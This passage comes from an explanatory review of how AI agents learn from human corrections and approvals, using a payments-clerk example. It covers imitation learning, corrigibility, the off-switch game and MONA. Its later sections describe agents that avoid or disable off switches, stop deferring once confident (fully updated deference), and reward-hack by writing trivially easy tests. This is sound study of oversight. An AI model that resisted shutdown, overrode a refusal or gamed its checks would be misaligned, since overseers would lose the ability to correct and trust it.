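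After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the expected loss from mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes within a few steps. The proof also assumes that some policy can closely match the expert in the states the agent visits. *Physical AI* notes that, because of such assumptions, the result doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data.

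Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. When they trained a policy only on a person's laps, more laps made no difference, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Policies that copied it often got stuck up against one, where the expert had never been. DAgger collected labels for that position, and its policies learned to get unstuck. Similarly, the clerk's agent might learn to handle the bank's error message from a few corrections made with the message on the screen, but it would learn nothing about the message from a hundred more flawless recordings.

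A planning program can easily label thousands of states, but people find it awkward. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people need to feel the effect of their actions to act well. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's steering never affects the car. Another version makes a weighted random choice at every moment between carrying out her action and the agent's. The car then seems slow to respond, so she may overcorrect, and the agent learns from her overcorrections.

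In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the agent drives until the expert decides it is in trouble. She takes over, steers back to safety and returns control when she is ready. The system records her actions only while she is in control.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a road with stationary cars to weave between. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions and had five more rounds of training, most with 2,000 new labels. In simulation, the rate of leaving the road or hitting a car fell faster and more steadily for the human-gated policy than for the others. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the agent was in control more of the time. The researchers hypothesize that the expert's labels had got worse.

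Their method also estimates where the policy is unreliable, by measuring the disagreement between the outputs of the several neural networks that make up the policy. The system records this disagreement whenever the expert takes over and sets a threshold at the average from the last quarter of the takeovers. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but they suggest that a car could later use it to determine when to switch to a more cautious controller.

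Human gating lets the expert decide when to correct the agent, so the agent gets no corrections for mistakes she misses. Kelly and colleagues advise against the method when an expert can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. Their advice rules out human gating for a clerk who looks at the agent's payments only on Fridays.

The agent can instead ask for help when it is unsure, so the expert doesn't have to watch all the time, but *Physical AI* notes that this works only as well as the estimates of uncertainty that trigger the requests. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) adds that how useful the corrections are depends on when the expert takes over, and it uses the expert's feedback to adjust that timing. If the clerk takes the mouse when the agent opens the wrong purchase order, she shows it how to find the right one, whereas if she waits until it has paid, she shows it how to cancel a payment.

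### When the agent cannot represent the person's reason

People can also correct an agent without taking over the whole task. Celemin and colleagues compare this to a tennis coach who tells a player to change the angle of a stroke slightly. The simplest way to make this kind of correction to a robot arm is to push it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied an arm that carries a cup while a person beside it pushes it to correct its path. The robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's height above the table and its tilt. After a push, the usual learning rule is

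new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path),

where α sets how far the weights move. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from her body, and the push happens to lower it a little as well. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, the height is all it can learn from, so it starts carrying cups lower. It comes just as close to her as before.

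The clerk's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it considers only the size of the invoice and whether the supplier is on file. The clerk stops a £1,400 payment to a supplier the firm has used for years, because the bank details on the invoice have changed since last month. The agent can't represent that reason, so it learns to hold large invoices. A week later, it pays a fraudster who has sent a £600 invoice in a known supplier's name, with new bank details.

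This problem is called a misspecified hypothesis space, meaning that the person's goal isn't among the goals the agent can consider. Keeping probabilities for several goals doesn't solve it. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely explanations for the stopped payment, and the chance of her stopping it is 2 in 1,000 under one and 1 in 1,000 under the other. After the agent rescales the results to add up to 1, the explanations have probabilities of 67% and 33%. It would have got the same figures if the chances had been 80% and 40%, so the rescaled probabilities don't show that both explanations made her action very unlikely.

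In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot should also estimate how well its best explanations fit the person's behavior. They model the chance of an action as proportional to exp(−β × cost), so the person nearly always picks a low-cost action if β is large and acts at random if β is 0. Developers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with the weights. When no set of weights explains what the person did, small values of β become more probable. Her action then looks almost equally likely under every set of weights, so the robot's beliefs about her goal hardly change.

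That calculation is too slow to run in full while a person is pushing the arm. The 2018 method asks instead whether she could have caused the same change in the robot's features with less effort. Its estimate is

β = k / (2 × (effort of her push − least effort needed)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, and effort is the squared size of the forces. For an arm with seven joints, an actual effort of 12 and a least effort of 11.5 give a β of 7. If an effort of 2 would have been enough, β is 0.35. A person who wanted the cup lower would have pushed down. Someone who pushed mostly sideways probably wanted something else, so the robot learns little about height. If the robot were certain that a push had nothing to do with its features, it wouldn't change its weights at all.

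Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting, and close to 0 when it didn't. The irrelevant pushes still changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things. In a second study, 12 people corrected the height or tilt of a cup, with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's path stayed significantly closer to the desired one than the ordinary robot's, but when the feature was present, the difference wasn't significant. Participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

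They had no reason to think it understood them better. A robot that learns less from a correction avoids learning something false, but it still hasn't learned what the person meant, so the person has to repeat the correction until someone gives the robot the missing feature. An agent that detects a poor fit could at least tell the clerk that it doesn't know why she stopped the payment. Bobu and colleagues call for more work on showing people what a robot has learned.

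They also warn that a robot with many hypotheses may find one that fits a correction fairly well by chance, and treat the remaining mismatch as the person's error. Only many varied corrections would then show that no single hypothesis fits them all. This limitation matters a great deal for agents built on language models, which can generate a plausible reason for almost any correction. When the user of *DoubleAgents* removed two names from a list, the sample description already contained a theory about faculty members. An agent could just as easily write "She holds invoices over £1,000". To see that this is wrong, it would have to notice that she had paid dozens of larger invoices to known suppliers herself.

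### Correcting an agent in words

The clerk can avoid some of this guesswork by writing "hold any invoice whose bank details have changed". The agent then has to recognise this as a lasting instruction, remember it, and follow it next month. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *TellOnce* that agents often fail to follow instructions even when those instructions are available to them.

They started from 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, and extracted 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour had gone against one of the user's corrections. From these they built 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. The task prompts didn't mention these preferences. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

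| What the agent had from past corrections | Checks passed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, and a checker that applied them | 70.1% |

Agents given all the rules still failed 45% of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the job. The percentages reflect one user's preferences, so they don't show how often agents ignore people in general. The last condition changed both the wording of the rules and the checking, so the table doesn't show the effect of each change.

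*TellOnce* is a layer of software that turns corrections into rules and checks without retraining the model. It works in six steps:

1. **Detection.** A model reads the user's latest message on its own and decides whether it may contain a correction. When in doubt, it assumes that it does.
2. **Interpretation.** The model reads the recent conversation to find out what the user is referring to. It notes what she rejects and what she still accepts, with exact quotations from her message.
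3. **Scope.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to the current task, so the system stores nothing. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project. If the scope remains unclear, no lasting rule results.
4. **Reconciliation.** The system compares the correction with its existing rules and may keep, revise, replace or add a rule. It deletes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. "Be detailed this time" leaves a rule about short answers in place, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
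5. **Compilation.** The system prepares a check for the rule, which states when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs and what counts as a violation. Ordinary code handles a few simple requirements, such as a word limit, and a language model judges the rest. A clear rule with no reliable check stays as written guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
6. **Validation.** The system writes between three and nine test cases for the check. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and the check itself gets every case right. The system can revise a failed check up to three times.

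Under these rules, "don't pay this one" would stop one payment and teach the agent nothing lasting, which is a sensible reading of an ambiguous message. To make the correction last, the clerk would have to write "from now on". A language model would then check her rule about changed bank details, because the rule has a condition. The model could block a payment beforehand but not undo one afterwards. If it had no access to last month's bank details, it would return "unknown", and the agent would get a reminder but could still pay.

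Zhou and colleagues tested the detection and scope steps on 192 instructions. The system stored none of the 48 that applied only to the current task, and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It stored 113 of the 120 that should have become lasting rules. For 105 of those 120, two judges agreed that the extracted rule kept the intended meaning and scope. At that rate, a user who gave eight lasting corrections could expect the system to miss one or record it incorrectly.

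The main experiments used simulated users. A language model played three people with different preferences and corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what the agents had stored and gave them new tasks with no further corrections. ClawArena tests work in a set of files that changes as the task goes on, and MemoryArena, in the part they used, tests travel planning. The figures show how often an agent violated at least one preference that applied:

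| Test and model | No memory | PGMem, the best rival system | Relevant rules as text | Full *TellOnce* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
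| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Scores on the tasks themselves stayed about the same. In travel planning, most of the improvement came from well-written rules, and the checks added at most 2.7 percentage points. On ClawArena, the checks added about 15 or 16 points, but agents still violated a preference on more than a third of the questions.

A simulated user may be easier to learn from than a real one. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with five researchers at 790 moments in the researchers' work with agents. The simulated user issued a correction at 95% of the moments when the researcher had issued one, and stayed silent at 94% of the moments when the researcher had said nothing. But its correction matched the researcher's preference only 67% of the time. In the main experiments, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, extracted the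 rules, ran the checks and scored the results. It may therefore have interpreted a vague preference the same way when checking as when scoring, while a real user might have interpreted it differently.

### From corrected answers to new cases

A good correction should help with cases the overseer never saw. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this on a table of 159 records from cancer immunotherapy trials. Doctors often ask about things the table doesn't list, such as which trials used a platinum drug. The system selects the relevant trials with a database query, then works out the missing value, often with a short program it can reuse.

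The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by giving the system the right values for 299 questions. The system used these to write and validate 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the average F1 score for the derived values, which penalises both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To test whether the system had only memorised answers about particular trials, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned something more general than the corrected answers.

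The improvement was uneven. Of 31 types of question, 10 improved by more than a point and 20 barely changed. Scores on dosing schedules went from 21.0% to 93.1%. On the 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels in tumours, the score fell from 100% to 5.9%. The system had learned a rule for a similar type of question and applied it to these too.

If every question counts equally, that failure lowered the average by only about 1.3 points, so someone who looked only at the average would have seen a clear success. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule. The expert would have to check where a rule applies as well as whether it is right, because the rule behind this failure was presumably right for the questions it came from. The simulated corrections were also always correct, whereas a busy doctor would sometimes make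 mistakes.

### Whether corrections add up safely

Developers often keep their corrections in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, propose adding a rule whenever a reviewer's comment identifies a type of mistake that could recur. They claim that the set of errors the agent can detect in its own work then grows and never shrinks. Over four weeks at Microsoft, their file went from 5 to 18 behavioural rules, along with coding standards and a checklist. They tracked nine types of error and report no recurrences in 74 "exposures".

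That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A rule added in the first of the 11 sessions counts as ten exposures, one added in the second counts as nine, and so on, so the total includes every later session, whether or not the agent had a chance to repeat the mistake. Three of the sessions were devoted to investigating incidents or maintaining a repository, where an agent may have had no occasion to make some of these errors. Even 74 real chances without a recurrence would be compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 4%. There was also no comparison with agents that lacked the rules, so we don't know how often the errors would have recurred without them. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe the result as observational and acknowledge the missing comparison.

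The claim holds only if the agent follows every rule, the rules are correct and they don't interfere with one another. In the *TellOnce* tests, agents broke rules they had just read. Showing them only the relevant rules lowered the violation rate by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points, so adding rules to the file may make each one a little less effective. The anti-VEGF questions show that a new rule can also make an agent lose an ability it already had.

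Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty ran into one conflict themselves. An early rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain kind after use. A later rule forbade it to dispose of one type of network client, an object of that kind that the software framework manages itself. A person noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team fixed it by narrowing the first rule. This conflict was easy to settle because the right answer depends on the framework's documented behaviour. If the clerk's manager writes "pay small invoices without delay" and the clerk writes "hold new suppliers", the agent can't look up in any documentation what to do with a £300 invoice from a new supplier.

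The researchers also warn that a wrong rule amplifies errors, because the agent treats it as authoritative in every session. They rely on human review to keep such rules out, but only 7 of the first 18 rules came from human reviewers. The others came from automated review tools, production failures and problems the agent itself had found.

Rules that each seem reasonable can also be too broad together. Suppose the clerk wants to hold only large invoices from new suppliers, which make up 35 of every 100 invoices with a matching order. After the £4,200 invoice, the agent stores "hold invoices of £1,000 or more". After another bad payment, it stores "hold suppliers not on file". Together, these rules hold 75 of every 100 invoices, including 40 that she would have let the agent pay. The agent now pays only small invoices from known suppliers, like the three in her original recording.

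She could catch this by keeping the invoices she has already judged and, after each correction, running the agent on all of them without sending any money. If a new rule changes the agent's answer for one of these invoices, either the rule is too broad or she has changed her mind. The test can't reveal mistakes on kinds of invoice she has never judged.

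## Approving actions, and when an agent should ask and accept a refusal

A correction usually comes after the agent has proposed or done something wrong. The clerk could instead make the agent ask before it pays, but with four hundred invoices a month, she won't want to answer every time. How often the agent must ask depends on whether she approves single payments, a rule, or a class of future payments.

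### What an approval commits the overseer to

If the clerk approves the £4,200 payment, the firm can lose at most £4,200 on it. But an agent that learns from approvals may also treat her approval as evidence about other new suppliers.

Approving a rule commits her to every case the rule covers, whether or not she thought of it. An agent following the rule "Pay invoices under £1,000 from suppliers on file" would pay a £600 invoice from a known supplier whose bank details changed last week. She is also committed to whatever the agent takes the words to mean, as she found with "routine".

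Approving a class of actions limits what the agent may do without asking, and lets it choose within that limit. An agent allowed to pay up to £500 to any supplier on a list could also hold such an invoice, or pay the same one twice by mistake. Sixty payments a month at the limit would come to £30,000, and a supplier could split a £1,400 bill into three parts to stay under it. A monthly cap and an expiry date would reduce the possible loss. The clerk's bank can enforce a payment limit however the agent interprets her words, but it can't check whether an invoice matches a purchase order. She can withdraw an approval later, but that won't bring back money already paid.

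### Confidence thresholds and the cost of asking

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and her colleagues at MIT built interface agents, programs that watched a person use software such as an email reader and learned to do some of the work. When a new message arrived, the agent compared it with earlier ones and predicted what the user would do. It calculated its confidence from how similar the earlier messages were and how consistently the user had handled them. The user set two confidence thresholds, a higher one called "do-it" and a lower one called "tell-me". The agent acted on its own if its confidence was above the do-it threshold, suggested the action and waited for confirmation if it was between the two, and did nothing if it was below the tell-me threshold.

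The thresholds are easy to understand, and a cautious user can raise them. But the confidence score measures only how well the agent can predict the user from past cases. It doesn't reflect that a wrong payment is worse than a misfiled email, so the user has to allow for that when setting the thresholds.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that an agent should set its thresholds for acting and asking by weighing the possible benefits and harms. His example was a program that read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

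Suppose a payment the clerk wants is worth 10, a payment she doesn't want is worth −10, and holding an invoice is worth 0. Asking her subtracts 1 for the interruption, and we assume for now that she always answers correctly. If p is the probability that she wants the payment, acting without asking has an expected value of 20p − 10, and asking has an expected value of 10p − 1.

| Probability that she wants the payment | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
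|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | Act |

The agent should ask whenever p is between 10% and 90%. If a wrong payment cost 90 instead of 10, the upper limit would rise to about 99%. If the clerk were busier and each interruption cost 5, asking would never be the best option.

These thresholds depend on numbers that someone has to supply and on the agent's probability estimate, which may be wrong. An agent that has learned "pay whatever matches an order" may be 99% sure that the clerk wants the £4,200 invoice paid, and will then pay it without asking under either scheme.

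### Treating the task as a game with a shared goal

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the whole relationship between a person and a learning robot as a game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. In every round, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did.

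A robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might adopt the person's reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. In their game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it learns how to do so.

Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching the robot. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Say a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not how slightly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, her own items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot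 would make 50 of each, worth 50. In the same way, the clerk might spend two extra minutes recording how she holds an invoice from a new supplier.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers who steered a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. The researchers acknowledge that the best pair of strategies assumes the two players can coordinate in advance, which people and robots can't do in practice. Finding that pair also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person acted to teach the robot, the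 robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up with more reward.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also learn something about what a person wants from her refusal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied in *The Off-Switch Game* whether this gives an agent a reason to let someone stop it. Their robot can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

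If a payment is worth +10 to the clerk with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never makes a mistake would allow the payment when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she allows only a share 1 − e of the good payments and lets through a share e of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth

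0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| Overseer | Value of deferring to her | Compared with acting at once (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 6 | Better |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 4 | Better |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 2 | The same |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Worse |
| Approves everything | 2 | The same |
| Refuses everything | 0 | Worse |

An overseer who approves everything out of habit makes the agent's proposals pointless, because the same payments would go through without them. If asking had any downside, an agent that expected this would do better not to ask.

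The error rate an agent can tolerate in its overseer depends on how sure the agent already is. When a good payment gains as much as a bad one loses, and the agent thinks the payment is more likely good than bad, deferring beats acting only if the overseer's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, where p is the agent's probability that the payment is good. An agent that is 90% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 10% of the time, and one that is 99% sure needs an overseer who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Larger losses make deferring worthwhile at higher error rates. If a bad payment would lose 500 and a good one would gain 10, an agent that is 99% sure should defer to anyone who is wrong less than about 34% of the time.

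Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who never errs. The agent then never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. For people who do err, they assume that mistakes are more common when less is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she would answer wrongly about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 45% of the time when they are 1.

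They also work out the agent's gain from deferring when its uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × (average slope of her approval) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the agent's best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. If she decides at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains, so her refusal gives the agent no useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler's commands are weak evidence of whether the car is driving badly, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

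An agent can be too uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that was more uncertain than its evidence justified, it had a stronger incentive to defer but was less useful to its owner. The loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. A clerk whose agent was permanently unsure about every invoice would again have to answer four hundred questions a month.

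### Does uncertainty make an agent accept a refusal?

An AI system that accepts being stopped or changed is called corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition from 2015 by Soares and colleagues, under which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. The off-switch game suggests a way to get this behaviour without programming obedience directly:

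1. The agent's objective is to do what the overseer wants.
2. It is uncertain what that is.
3. She refuses bad actions more often than good ones, so a refusal makes it more likely that the action is bad.
4. If she is reliable enough, the action is then worth less than stopping, so the agent stops.

If an overseer who errs 10% of the time refuses the payment in the example, the probability that the payment is good falls from 60% to 14%, and its expected value falls from 2 to about −7. An agent that meets the first two conditions would lose on average by paying anyway.

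In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined what happens when the person giving orders makes mistakes. In their model, the person gives the robot an order in each round. The robot updates its estimate of what she wants, then either follows the order or does something else. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys her.

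In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. This helped her as long as the robot's model of her was right. When the model lacked some of the features she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often, and she could have been better off with one that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm, so the researchers recommend giving the model too many features rather than too few.

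Like the robot arm that had no feature for distance from people, the clerk's agent may be unable to explain an order. If its reward depends only on how much it pays, either paying in full or paying nothing is at least as good as paying half, whatever weight it gives to the amount, so its model can't explain an order to pay half as a deposit.

Milli and colleagues use this kind of misfit as a warning sign. Their robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten rounds in their experiment). Meanwhile, it estimates the person's goal from each order separately and checks whether that estimate would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. The test relies on estimating the goal by picking the weights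 that make the order most likely, without using prior beliefs.

A refusal may not settle what a person wants, even if she never errs. Suppose a clerk holds an invoice instead of paying it. Holding is the only right choice under one possible goal, but it is just as good as paying under another. An agent that initially gave the two goals equal probability, and assumes she picks evenly among equally good actions, can be only 67% sure that she objects to paying. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the agent's confidence has such a limit whenever the best actions under one goal are also among the best under another, and connects this limit to incorrigibility. The paper studies a solution in which the person considers what her action will teach the agent, and the agent takes this into account when interpreting it. For the clerk, that might mean giving a reason when she refuses.

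### An error in the agent's own goal

The agent might also be wrong about what it is uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming mistake can make an agent ignore a refusal. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

In Carey's games, a risky action is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign for a minus, which makes the agent value the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the person, but it rates the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing she says about θ can change what it does. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Her average result is therefore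 negative, however well she plays.

Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent also calculates that carrying on is worth more than the 0 it would get by shutting down. Carey then programs the agent to shut down whenever the human tells it to, regardless of its calculations. She can now order the safe action first and shut the agent down if it takes the risky path, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the switch works, it does, and the game becomes a losing one again.

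Two obvious fixes also fail. If the designer gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, even an agent that works properly shuts down and does nothing useful. The designer can instead make the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the agent slightly better off, for example by letting it reuse the computing resources that the switch takes up.

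Milli and colleagues' trial period wouldn't catch every error of this kind either. Carey describes an agent that can't tell a better action from a worse one because its software records both under the same name. The clerk's agent might log "hold for a query" and "reject" as the same action. It would predict her log entries perfectly during the trial and afterwards reject every invoice she wanted to query.

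Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as few things as possible being right. A small, separate module, with code short enough for people to verify, could detect shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but doesn't provide one. Carey put the errors in the games deliberately, so the games can't show how common such errors are. They do show that an agent's uncertainty about its goal can't protect people against mistakes that the uncertainty doesn't cover. For the clerk, a payment limit at the bank is a simple version of the separate module, because it works even if the agent has misunderstood everything she has taught it.

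### Fully updated deference

Even an agent without programming errors may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised this objection with the Berkeley researchers who developed these games, and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose makers believe that it tries to satisfy human preferences. The AI actually plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. If people objected, it might change the colour but would still make the paperclips.

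The general objection is that the agent defers because the overseer's answer contains information about her goal, which it could also get by watching her, asking questions or reading her files. Once it has learned all it can, her refusal gives it no new information, so it has no reason to stop. An agent that foresees this may also decide to avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act. If the right goal was never among those it considered, it ends up confident in a wrong one and resists correction.

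Calculations from the off-switch game support the same conclusion. If watching the clerk raises the agent's confidence from 60% to 99%, the error rate it can tolerate in her falls from 40% to 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn about the goal only through the pressing of the switch. If it had another source of information about the goal, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. In the example, deferring to a clerk who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, while relying on a source that errs 2% of the time is worth 5.8.

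Making the agent's uncertainty permanent would not prevent this, because an agent that can't learn what the overseer wants from anything it observes can't learn it from her refusal either. It would choose whatever has the best average value across its list of possible goals, and so behave as if it had one fixed goal.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent which has correctly learned everything about the overseer's goal will do what she wants, so little is lost if it overrules a mistaken refusal. They think the danger comes from leaving the right goal off the agent's list of possible goals, or from handling evidence badly, which other approaches must also deal with. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an online comment on the dispute, agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference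 very compelling.

The reply is right about where the error lies, but it depends on the assumption that the agent's designers haven't made such an error, even though people want to be able to stop an agent mainly because of that possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the assumption harder to accept, because an agent that predicts a person perfectly can still be wrong about what she wants.

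The problem also seems a long way off for the clerk's agent. It has only three recordings and a few corrections, so it has plenty left to learn, and her goals will change when the firm's budget or suppliers do. She may also know facts that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know a person's goal exactly and still choose something the person knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some information. If a supplier phones to say that someone has been sending invoices in its name, the agent has good reason to accept her refusal however well it understands her preferences, provided it allows for the possibility that she knows something it doesn't.

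### Agents that aim for approval

The agents in these games choose actions for their consequences, and accept a refusal only if that leads to better consequences. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a different design, which he called an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it carefully, and takes the action with the highest estimate. She doesn't have to be present when it acts. If she would give a low rating to paying the invoice after she said no, the agent doesn't pay it, whether or not it is uncertain about her goals.

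*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tests it. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want and that requires at least two steps.

Imagine that the clerk's agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it pays an invoice within the rules, which allow payments only to suppliers on file. It could learn to add every new supplier to the file first and pay the invoice afterwards. Say the extra step costs 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so adding the supplier is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 (without discounting), and the agent learns the trick. *MONA* scores each step only by its immediate reward and by the overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

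score of a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

If the clerk sees no particular use in adding the supplier and gives it 0, the step scores −0.1 and the agent doesn't learn it, even if she doesn't recognise the trick. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose usefulness she can see.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly in this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad step sound sensible.

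*MONA* compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The *MONA* agent scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

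In the second setting, which is closer to office work, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

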